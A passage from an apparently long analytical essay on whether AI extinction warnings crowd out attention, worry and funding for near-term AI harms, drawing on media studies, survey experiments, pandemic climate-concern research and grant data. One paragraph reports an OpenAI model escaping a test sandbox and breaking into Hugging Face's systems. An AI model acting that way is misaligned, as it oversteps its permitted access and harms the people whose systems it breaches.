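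Coverage of danger grew faster than coverage of AI as a whole. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to find sentences about situations such as warnings, attacks and threats. The share of articles with at least one such sentence rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after, or from roughly 300 articles to 2,260. Two of the researchers read 400 of these sentences. By one's count, the share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64%, and by the other's from 31% to 67.5%. Much of the increase came from concrete near-term harms such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The share about vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other. Some of these sentences may have been about extinction.

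Ryazanov and colleagues thought it safe to say that almost any topic related to AI got more space after November 2022 than before. This is good evidence that coverage of near-term risks did not shrink, but it doesn't show much about whether long-term risks took space from them, because the release of ChatGPT caused most of the growth and could have hidden such an effect. The data also end on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so they miss nearly all the coverage of that statement.

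*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller study of Swedish newspaper opinion pieces from 2016 to October 2023. The researchers searched an archive for pieces that mentioned AI and found 74 that were really about it. Three of them divided up the pieces and judged that 31 mainly argued about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. Both kinds of risk piece became more frequent after ChatGPT came out, but the short-term kind increased more. A small group of people wrote the long-term pieces, including one mathematician who wrote four of the 11. None were by computer scientists, politicians or campaigning organisations.

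The Swedish material also includes an apparent exchange between the two sides of this dispute. On 18 February 2023, the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* ran a piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it ran another whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson co-wrote both that piece and the study, so a colleague classified it. The timing suggests that the second piece was a reply. If so, the warning gave critics an occasion to write about near-term problems in the same newspaper within a week. This happens on opinion pages because editors like to print replies. It may not happen on news pages, since an editor who has just run a long report on extinction has no particular reason to follow it with one on biased hiring software.

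### What article counts leave out

All of these counts weight articles equally, so a report on extinction that fills the front page counts the same as a paragraph about deepfakes at the end of a business story. None of the studies measured where an article appeared, how long it was or how many people read it. Long-term risks could therefore have taken a small share of all articles but a much larger share of the most prominent ones.

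The counts also include few articles from the newspapers that other journalists follow most closely. The two largest studies lost most of their articles to paywalls and dead links, and Ryazanov and colleagues left out *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* because they charge readers. One qualitative study does include such papers. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit read coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics of the press had assumed, but comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three. Magalhães complained that the papers presented AI as inevitable and gave too little space to people who wanted to resist it. He too is describing views being crowded out, but he blames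 the assumption that AI will spread whatever anyone does. People on both sides of the extinction debate can hold that assumption.

An average can also hide short bursts. A share of 7% over 34 months could mean 7% every month, or 3% in most months and 30% in a few. This matters because a burst may come when editors are choosing what to cover or legislators are deciding what to do.

Nor did any of the researchers estimate what newspapers would have printed without the warnings, so the counts cannot give a displacement rate.

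### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* that Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving AI without enough caution and called for more coordination across the industry. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hopkins (2026) reported in a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, that the post had 104 million views within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

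A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball wondered why Coxon's posts had made such an impact when philosophers, physicists and Nobel laureates had been saying similar things for years. He thought they might have been the final straw after growing unease about AI. Events had also made the story more concrete. In July an OpenAI model had got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Within a week of Coxon's post, the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

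Television networks quickly took up the story, and Coxon appeared on CNN, Fox News, MS NOW and PBS. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Much of the evidence about later coverage comes from conservative media critics who disliked it, though they quote the broadcasts directly. According to Fox News' opinion column *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), NBC's *Today* opened on 14 September with the words "Doomsday warning!" The next day, ABC's *World News Tonight* opened with President Trump's dismissal of the warnings as a "hoax". In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) called AI the "consensus top story" of the three networks' evening newscasts.

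Extinction was therefore very prominent for at least a week, but it is harder to say how much of the news coverage it took up. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) complains of a "tidal wave" and of the "sheer volume of coverage", but gives no numbers.

### The charge of distraction in autumn 2026

Critics soon revived the complaints of 2023, this time aiming many of them at the press. Some of their objections were about other problems, though they often called these displacement too.

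Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, responded to Coxon's CNN interview on 10 September. In the subtitle of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. His main explanation is that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. If he is right, the warnings did damage even if no newspaper dropped a story about bias. Marcus also defended Coxon against personal attacks and welcomed what Coxon's posts revealed about the thinking inside the companies.

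Ball's first article on the subject, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), comes closer to the distraction argument. He listed fraud, child abuse imagery, copyright violations and political deepfakes as dangers that needed urgent legislation. He cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who had said that existential claims might create a smokescreen for such dangers, intentionally or not. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society, told him that warnings like Coxon's always get huge coverage because they tap into primal fears.

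Ball's most useful example is the coverage of the Hugging Face incident. Many outlets reported that the OpenAI model involved had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On her account, this was a story about a company's poor security, which is a near-term problem. Reporters who wrote about a machine out of control gave the same article a different subject, rather than dropping a separate article on corporate negligence. That loss would be missed in a count of articles by topic, which might even list the article under cybersecurity. The reverse can also happen, since people who worry about losing control of AI see the incident as an early example, and a report on lax security alone would leave out their concern.

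Karl Bode, a technology journalist, thought the press was neglecting pollution, harm to workers and artists, and above all corporate power. In Bode (2026), *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, he argued that doomsday stories let news organisations chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful. But he also thinks that their owners' interests keep them away from stories about corporate corruption. If so, they would have ignored corporate power with or without Coxon, and the extinction story displaced something else. That reflects worse on the press, but it also weakens the distraction argument.

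Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the charge most plainly in an interview with Axios on 2 November (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse, but said there were "1,000 other things" he was worried about that were already going to happen. His main example was jobs. He wanted governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and he feared that if panic about AI focused on extinction, nobody would be able to discuss anything else.

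Mollick's claim could in principle be tested. If extinction was taking all the attention, news about AI and jobs should have fallen below its expected level in September and October. But when asked what journalists were missing, he mentioned what happens inside companies, and said he was shocked by how rarely the views of workers and managers came up. That gap may have little to do with Coxon, since reporting from inside companies takes more time and money than interviewing an AI researcher.

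### Whether near-term stories lost out

We found no count of news stories about jobs, children or chatbots during those weeks, so the charge is untested. The critics showed that extinction was prominent and that they would have preferred other subjects, but not that coverage of those subjects fell.

A small piece of evidence to the contrary is *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, a 50-minute episode of WNYC's radio programme *On the Media* dated 18 September. About 20 minutes went to an interview on competing narratives about AI and its dangers. Most of the rest covered near-term risks, with one item on companies that use Reddit to manipulate what chatbots recommend and another on research into how persuasive chatbots are. A count based on titles would classify the whole episode as extinction coverage, though near-term risks got more of its time. The episode shows how a dramatic headline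 can bring an audience to less dramatic material, but a single episode of a programme about the media is hardly typical, and the producers might have run both near-term items anyway.

The effect probably differed between kinds of outlet. An evening newscast has a fixed length, so a long opening item shortens or removes something else. Newscasts rarely cover algorithmic bias on an ordinary night, so those of mid-September probably cut mainly subjects outside AI, such as politics, war or the weather. By contrast, the few AI reporters on a newspaper's technology desk would have been writing about AI anyway, and the time they spent on Coxon could easily have come from a story about chatbots or jobs. Coverage of long-term risks is therefore most likely to displace coverage of near-term ones where the audience is smaller and the reporting more specialised, which is also where much of the investigative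 work on AI harms begins.

A proper test would count stories and airtime on jobs, children and chatbots in the same outlets for several months before and after 8 September 2026, and record which stories led the programme or the page. It would compare outlets that covered Coxon heavily with those that barely mentioned him, such as local newspapers or news sites in countries where the story had little reach. The count would have to continue well into 2027, because an investigation shelved in September might not have been due until the following spring.

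## Whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another

Coverage of long-term AI risks could displace coverage of near-term ones without making the public less worried about them. If a newspaper drops a story about chatbots for one about extinction, its readers may feel no differently about chatbots. A parent whose teenager talks to a chatbot every evening, for example, may keep worrying whatever the news covers.

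The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people can only worry so much, so someone who becomes more worried about one threat will worry less about others. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) traces the idea to a 1991 paper and contrasts it with "affect generalisation", the rival hypothesis that a person frightened by one thing becomes more fearful about other things. Experimental evidence for the finite pool was thin for a long time. In a 2004 study of 14 farmers, those shown a forecast of a very dry spring worried more about the climate, and less about risks such as political uncertainty, than those who saw only information about past seasons.

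If worry is a finite pool, warnings that AI could cause extinction should make people less worried about bias, deepfakes and lost jobs, whereas affect generalisation should make them more worried.

### The Zurich experiments

The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part in more than one study.

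In each study, one group read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across groups.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi called this rating "capability", but came to suspect that it mixed how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In Study 2, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, participants gave all three ratings.

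The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
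| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so the adjusted p-values are a stricter test.

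As intended, people who read headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, whereas ratings of those harms should have fallen if the finite pool of worry applied. The only estimate that clearly passes the stricter standard, the rise of 0.18 in Study 1, supports affect generalisation. That rise was smaller in Study 3 and no longer significant after adjustment, so it is weak evidence that the two worries reinforce each other.

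Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is a little surprising because existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Perhaps people who think a catastrophe is far-fetched find it hard to rate its impact separately from its likelihood.

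### The result that points the other way

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. This difference was clearly significant before the adjustment for multiple tests, but afterward the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A critic of extinction warnings could fairly say that the main finding of "no distraction" depends partly on how strictly one corrects for multiple tests.

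Study 3 gives a stronger reason to doubt the result. It asked more people the same question and found a rise of 0.11. Its p-value implies that the effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2. But the two results differ by more than chance would normally produce, so differences between the studies may have affected them. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of about 0.15 points. This is less than 2% of the scale, and the true effect could easily be zero.

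Even if the fall in Study 2 was real, it might not mean that people had become less concerned. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may give job losses a 7 instead of an 8 because a 10 now means extinction. If anything, the same participants rated immediate harms as slightly more likely. A change in how people use a scale is still relevant to the distraction argument, because a legislator who ranks problems by severity makes the same kind of comparison.

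### What five headlines can show

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people dismiss near-term harms, but weaker evidence about a public that has spent years hearing about both kinds of risk.

By February 2024, nearly everyone in the experiments, including the control group, had probably already seen many of the 2023 warnings. The experiments therefore measured the effect of seeing five more headlines. If the earlier warnings had reduced concern about bias, they would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

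Participants also answered in the same session in which they read the headlines, so the results don't show what happens after months of repetition. Longer exposure can change people's views much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of existential risk from AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the estimates of the people least familiar with the subject changed most. An audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical, but the size of the change suggests that five headlines are a weak treatment. No study seems to have given people that much material on extinction and then asked them about deepfakes.

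Another limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants from Prolific. They balanced their samples for ideology and gender, but people who take paid online surveys probably know more about AI than most people do, which could make their views harder to change.

The most important limitation of ratings is that people can rate every risk as concerning. In May 2026, Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) found that 86% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI misinformation, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. These figures imply that at least 49% were concerned about all three. Ticking another box takes no effort, so someone can rate every risk highly and still spend all their time on one. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings and asked people to sign a petition, but their short article focuses on the ratings.

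None of the three questions asked about worry directly, either. People can think a harm likely and serious without losing sleep over it.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The qualifier is right because the experiments test whether people respond this way by default, not whether editors or campaigners could cause them to.

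Polls cover a longer period but can't isolate a cause. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose in every age group between 2024 and June 2026. Among people under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%. According to figures collected by the Longterm Wiki, YouGov found that the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June 2025. Both worries grew during these years, but this doesn't rule out a limited capacity for worry, because people may have worried less about something other than AI.

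### A test that made people choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used a method that does force a choice. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans a series of 15 screens, each with four short messages about AI, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

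Jobs scored highest on average, children also scored very well, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Some of the other rankings depended heavily on wording. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the theme's other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so a better-written warning about extinction might also have scored higher.

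This result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think immediate harms are more likely. It also suggests that extinction warnings might not displace much worry about other risks because they don't create much worry themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

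But the test can't show whether extinction and jobs compete for worry in ordinary life. The method scores messages against each other, so jobs could gain only if something else lost. A respondent who found all 18 messages alarming would still have had to pick a least compelling one on every screen. A test of distraction would also need to compare people who had read about extinction with people who hadn't, and nobody did this. The survey took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction on the evening news, so the ranking may have changed since.

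Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, take the risk of extinction seriously but recommend campaigning on near-term worries about jobs and children. They argue that this could make AI a more prominent political issue and create demand for measures that also reduce catastrophic risks. They found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. This evidence is suggestive at best, because more searches for regulation may not lead to laws against catastrophic risks.

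### Climate concern during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test, outside AI, of the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. Early in 2020, billions of people faced an urgent new threat, while climate change remained as serious as before. If worry is finite, concern about the climate should have fallen sharply.

*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compares the same people's views before and during the pandemic. Of 2,777 UK residents surveyed in April 2019, 1,858 answered again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Their answers did not change significantly on three of four measures of how serious climate change was. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. Participants also became slightly more convinced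 that climate change was real and that people were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19, but the two were almost level when the question was about the UK alone.

Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million tweets from the UK, and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. The highest monthly share in the later period was below the lowest in the earlier one. Tweets about the pandemic would lower the share of every other topic, but not by this much. If a fifth of all tweets had been about the pandemic, and everything else had shrunk in proportion, the share containing "climate" would still have been 0.116%.

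As in any before-and-after comparison, other events could have affected the result. School strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and news of Australian wildfires all occurred between the two surveys. They might have raised concern about the climate before the pandemic lowered it again. Evensen and colleagues consider this unlikely, because COVID-19 affected people's lives far more directly than any of those events. Participants who had heard of the protests or fires had not changed their views of the climate any more than those who had not.

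Berazneva, Graeber and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Bandwidth and Environmental Concerns in the Time of COVID*, avoided much of this problem by using a German survey that was already running when the crisis began. Chancellor Angela Merkel addressed the nation about the virus on 18 March 2020. Comparing answers from shortly before and after that date leaves little time for a protest or a wildfire to affect the results. Concern about the environment did not drop, and there was some evidence that it rose. The comparison is weaker evidence about later months, when any fatigue would have set in.

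Experiments are consistent with this. In May 2021, Ekinci and Van Lange asked about 400 people in the UK to read either an article about the threats of COVID-19 or one about the history of doors. The first group became more anxious, but this did not change their willingness to act for the environment. A second study, on help for refugees, had a similar result.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely. Their odds of being highly concerned about extreme weather were 2.35 times those of people the war had affected relatively little. This looks like worry spreading from one risk to another, but everyone answered only once, so anxious people may simply have given high answers to both questions. Some Ukrainians may also have been thinking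 of the environmental damage the war was causing.

The findings are not entirely consistent. Błaszczyk and Dyczek mention a study that found a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, as well as research on the 2008 recession in which economic worries seemed to displace climate ones. Evensen and colleagues suggest that the pandemic differed from the recession because climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after 2008. If so, concern about chatbots or deepfakes could be easier to displace, because it is only a few years old. Fear of job loss is much older than AI and is probably harder to displace.

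### Limited attention and limited worry

The survey results and the tweets seem to conflict only if attention and worry are the same thing. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured them separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. An earlier summary of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person became more worried about COVID-19, they also tended to worry more about climate change. Terrorism followed the same pattern as climate change, with less attention and more worry, even though it is unrelated to the virus.

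Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found an even bigger loss of attention. They counted every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020, and found that sharing of links about climate change fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly during that autumn's record wildfires, so people had probably not stopped caring about climate change.

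The main evidence for a finite pool of worry comes from Twitter. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found fewer tweets about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. They analysed nearly 19 million tweets, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). A limit on attention would be enough to produce this drop, but the remaining tweets also contained less fear and anger when the pandemic was at its worst. Smirnov and Hsieh read this change in tone as a sign that people were worrying less.

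Another possibility is that different people were tweeting. If members of the public who used to post angrily about the climate switched to lockdowns, more of the remaining climate tweets would have come from scientists and organisations, who write more calmly. The average tweet would then contain less fear even if nobody was less afraid. The British Psychological Society remarked about the UK study that being concerned about something doesn't necessarily mean tweeting about it.

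*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), a later study of nearly 24 million tweets, accounted for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 presidential election. It again found less fear and anxiety in climate tweets when COVID-19 surged, but the link weakened over the two years after 2020. The paper acknowledges that surveys support the attention hypothesis more strongly. On balance, the attention hypothesis seems the better explanation, because survey respondents report what they think, while the Twitter studies infer it from the words of whoever happened to post.

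A limit on attention is easier to explain than a limit on worry. Nobody can read two articles at once, but people can go weeks without thinking about a risk and worry about it again when someone mentions it.

Surveys tend to revive dormant worries, which is a problem for studies like these. Asking people how serious climate change is makes them think about it, and so restores, for a few seconds, the attention that the pandemic had taken away. Similarly, participants in the Zurich experiments who had just read about extinction were shown statements about immediate harms, which they rated highly. The experiments do not show what they would have thought about without the prompt. A better test of distraction would follow the headlines with an open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", and count how many people mentioned jobs or bias on their own.

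Less attention to a risk can matter even if people stay worried about it. In April 2022, political scientists ran an experiment on fuel taxes with more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries, one of several that Błaszczyk and Dyczek discuss. Reminding people of the climate crisis raised support for the taxes by 12 percentage points. When the survey also mentioned COVID-19 and Russian military aggression, almost all of that gain disappeared. The other crises had presumably made climate change less prominent when people decided about the tax, without changing whether they believed in it. Extinction warnings could likewise weaken support for a law on deepfakes without changing what people think of deepfakes.

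### Two risks from the same technology

Topics that people see as connected can gain attention together. While attention to climate change and terrorism fell during the pandemic, Sisco and colleagues found that attention to the economy and unemployment rose, because the pandemic was causing economic trouble. Zhu similarly found that news about the Gulf War raised concern about the recession. COVID-19 and climate change are separate threats, but extinction from AI and biased hiring software both involve AI, so attention to one may raise attention to the other.

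Many people who worry about extinction argue that explaining a new danger of AI won't make its other dangers look less frightening, and will more likely make them look more frightening. On this view, someone who learns that AI companies don't fully control their most advanced systems has a reason to distrust the same companies' chatbots. The small rise in Hoes and Gilardi's first study fits this argument, but the later studies provide little support for it.

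The connection between AI risks could also reduce attention to near-term ones. People may treat "the dangers of AI" as a single topic, so that attention to one danger leaves less for the others. Something roughly similar happened with online attention to the Sewol ferry disaster, where two targets of blame displaced each other within one story. If people come to equate "AI risk" with extinction, someone could be very worried about AI and never think of welfare algorithms. A person who finds talk of extinction ridiculous might also become more sceptical of every warning about AI, including the well-documented ones.

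Warnings about extinction may increase worry about some near-term harms and reduce worry about others. These warnings present AI as extremely capable, and an extremely capable machine could take people's jobs. But the case for worrying about biased or inaccurate systems usually rests on how badly AI can perform. Headlines about superhuman machines might therefore increase worry about jobs and reduce worry about errors. Averages across all immediate harms, like those in the table above, could be near zero because these two changes offset each other.

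The experiments also offer little evidence on the opposite complaint, that near-term worries crowd out long-term ones. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate harms, so the data could show whether this reduced worry about extinction, but the article focuses on whether concern about extinction distracts from immediate harms. A person could believe that preventing extinction would also deal with many lesser harms, and still fear that a public absorbed in those harms would settle for piecemeal fixes.

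Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, praised the Zurich paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which the paper tested, from distraction among the advocacy groups that influence policy. He no longer believed in the second kind either, but the paper could not settle it, because survey respondents can worry about as many risks as they like, while an organisation that spends a grant on one risk needs more money to work on another.

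## Grants and public money for the two agendas

Money spent on research into runaway AI comes at the expense of near-term work, such as audits of hiring software, only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. If the donor would otherwise have bought malaria nets, near-term work loses nothing. How much near-term work loses therefore depends on who the donors are and what else they would fund.

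### Who pays for work on near-term harms

Much of the money for independent work on AI's present harms comes from large American foundations with broad interests in justice, work, education and the arts. Two of them, Ford and MacArthur, supported Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and Timnit Gebru's DAIR. Buolamwini and Gebru both criticised the extinction warnings of 2023.

| Funder and recipient | Grants from 2019 to 2022 | Grants in 2023 |
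|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $210,000 (2019), $200,000 (2020), $570,000 over five years (2021) | $1.33 million over three years (August) |
| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | None known | $500,000 over two years |
| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years (2021) | $1.1 million over two years (August) |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1 million over two years (2021) | None known |

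Ford gave both groups more per year after the warnings. If each grant is spread evenly over its length, Ford's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $110,000 a year in the 2021 grant to about $440,000 in the 2023 grant, and its grants to DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. MacArthur's record is less clear. Its grant to DAIR would have run out in 2023, and without a renewal, DAIR's yearly income from the two foundations would eventually have fallen from about $830,000 to $550,000. MacArthur's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League may also have come before the warnings, since only the year is certain.

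Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have started work on its August grants before anyone signed a statement about extinction. The grants make it unlikely that the warnings quickly drove away the main donors to near-term work, but they don't rule out a slower loss of those donors.

On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. They set no timeline, so it is hard to tell which later grants count towards the total.

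A larger pledge followed in October 2025, when ten foundations launched Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation described as a $500 million initiative over five years. Ford and MacArthur took part in both pledges, so adding the two together could count some money twice. Members make some Humanity AI grants together and others on their own with advice from the group, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, so the $500 million is not a single fund. MacArthur, for instance, announced $10 million of its own "aligned" grants. It calls the full $500 million new investment, but some members might have made similar grants anyway.

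The joint grants have been small so far. In May 2026 the coalition announced "more than $18 million", but the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows that only $8 million of this, or 1.6% of the five-year pledge, had recipients. Ten organisations, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute, got $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project that brings communities together in libraries to discuss AI. The coalition kept the other $10 million for an open call, which opened on 10 September with a deadline of 21 October (Humanity AI, 2026). Members' separate grants could add a great deal to the $8 million, but the coalition's announcements don't give a running total.

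Not all of this money goes to near-term risks, either. The open call covers education, work and the arts, and applicants can propose to build AI "on community terms" as well as to challenge harmful systems. One of the first ten grants supports art and technology about collective memory. Counting only research and advocacy on AI harms would give a total below $500 million.

### Who pays for work on long-term risks

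Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest known funder of AI safety. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set it up and provide much of its money. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

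These totals cover technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (attracting and training people for the field). They exclude biosecurity, which received more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. They are also commitments, some covering several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. That is 20 times the total of the joint grants Humanity AI had awarded by May.

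Other safety funders are much smaller. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million in 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropists set up in late 2023, had a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

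Funding from AI companies and their owners could soon far exceed all of these sums. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and Anthropic went public in November 2026.

| Money | Size | What the figure measures | Planned use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's assets | About $167 billion | Value of its OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 | AI risks, medical research, effects on jobs and other programmes |
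| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | 5% of Anthropic's shares, at the price on 23 November 2026 | Undecided, with effects on jobs as one example |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | About $76 billion | An estimate at $95 a share | Each employee's choice |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | About $112 billion | 80% of their shares, at the price when the company went public | Undecided |

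Hardly any of this has reached a charity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.02% of its assets. Its grantmaking then increased. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* report, the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million.

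Anthropic's money is further off. Canelakes (2026) found in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company had set no timetable for its fund and, in its filing with regulators, described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees mostly can't sell or give away their shares until spring 2027. The value also moves with the share price. An estimate of the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match fell from $156 billion to $144 billion in four days.

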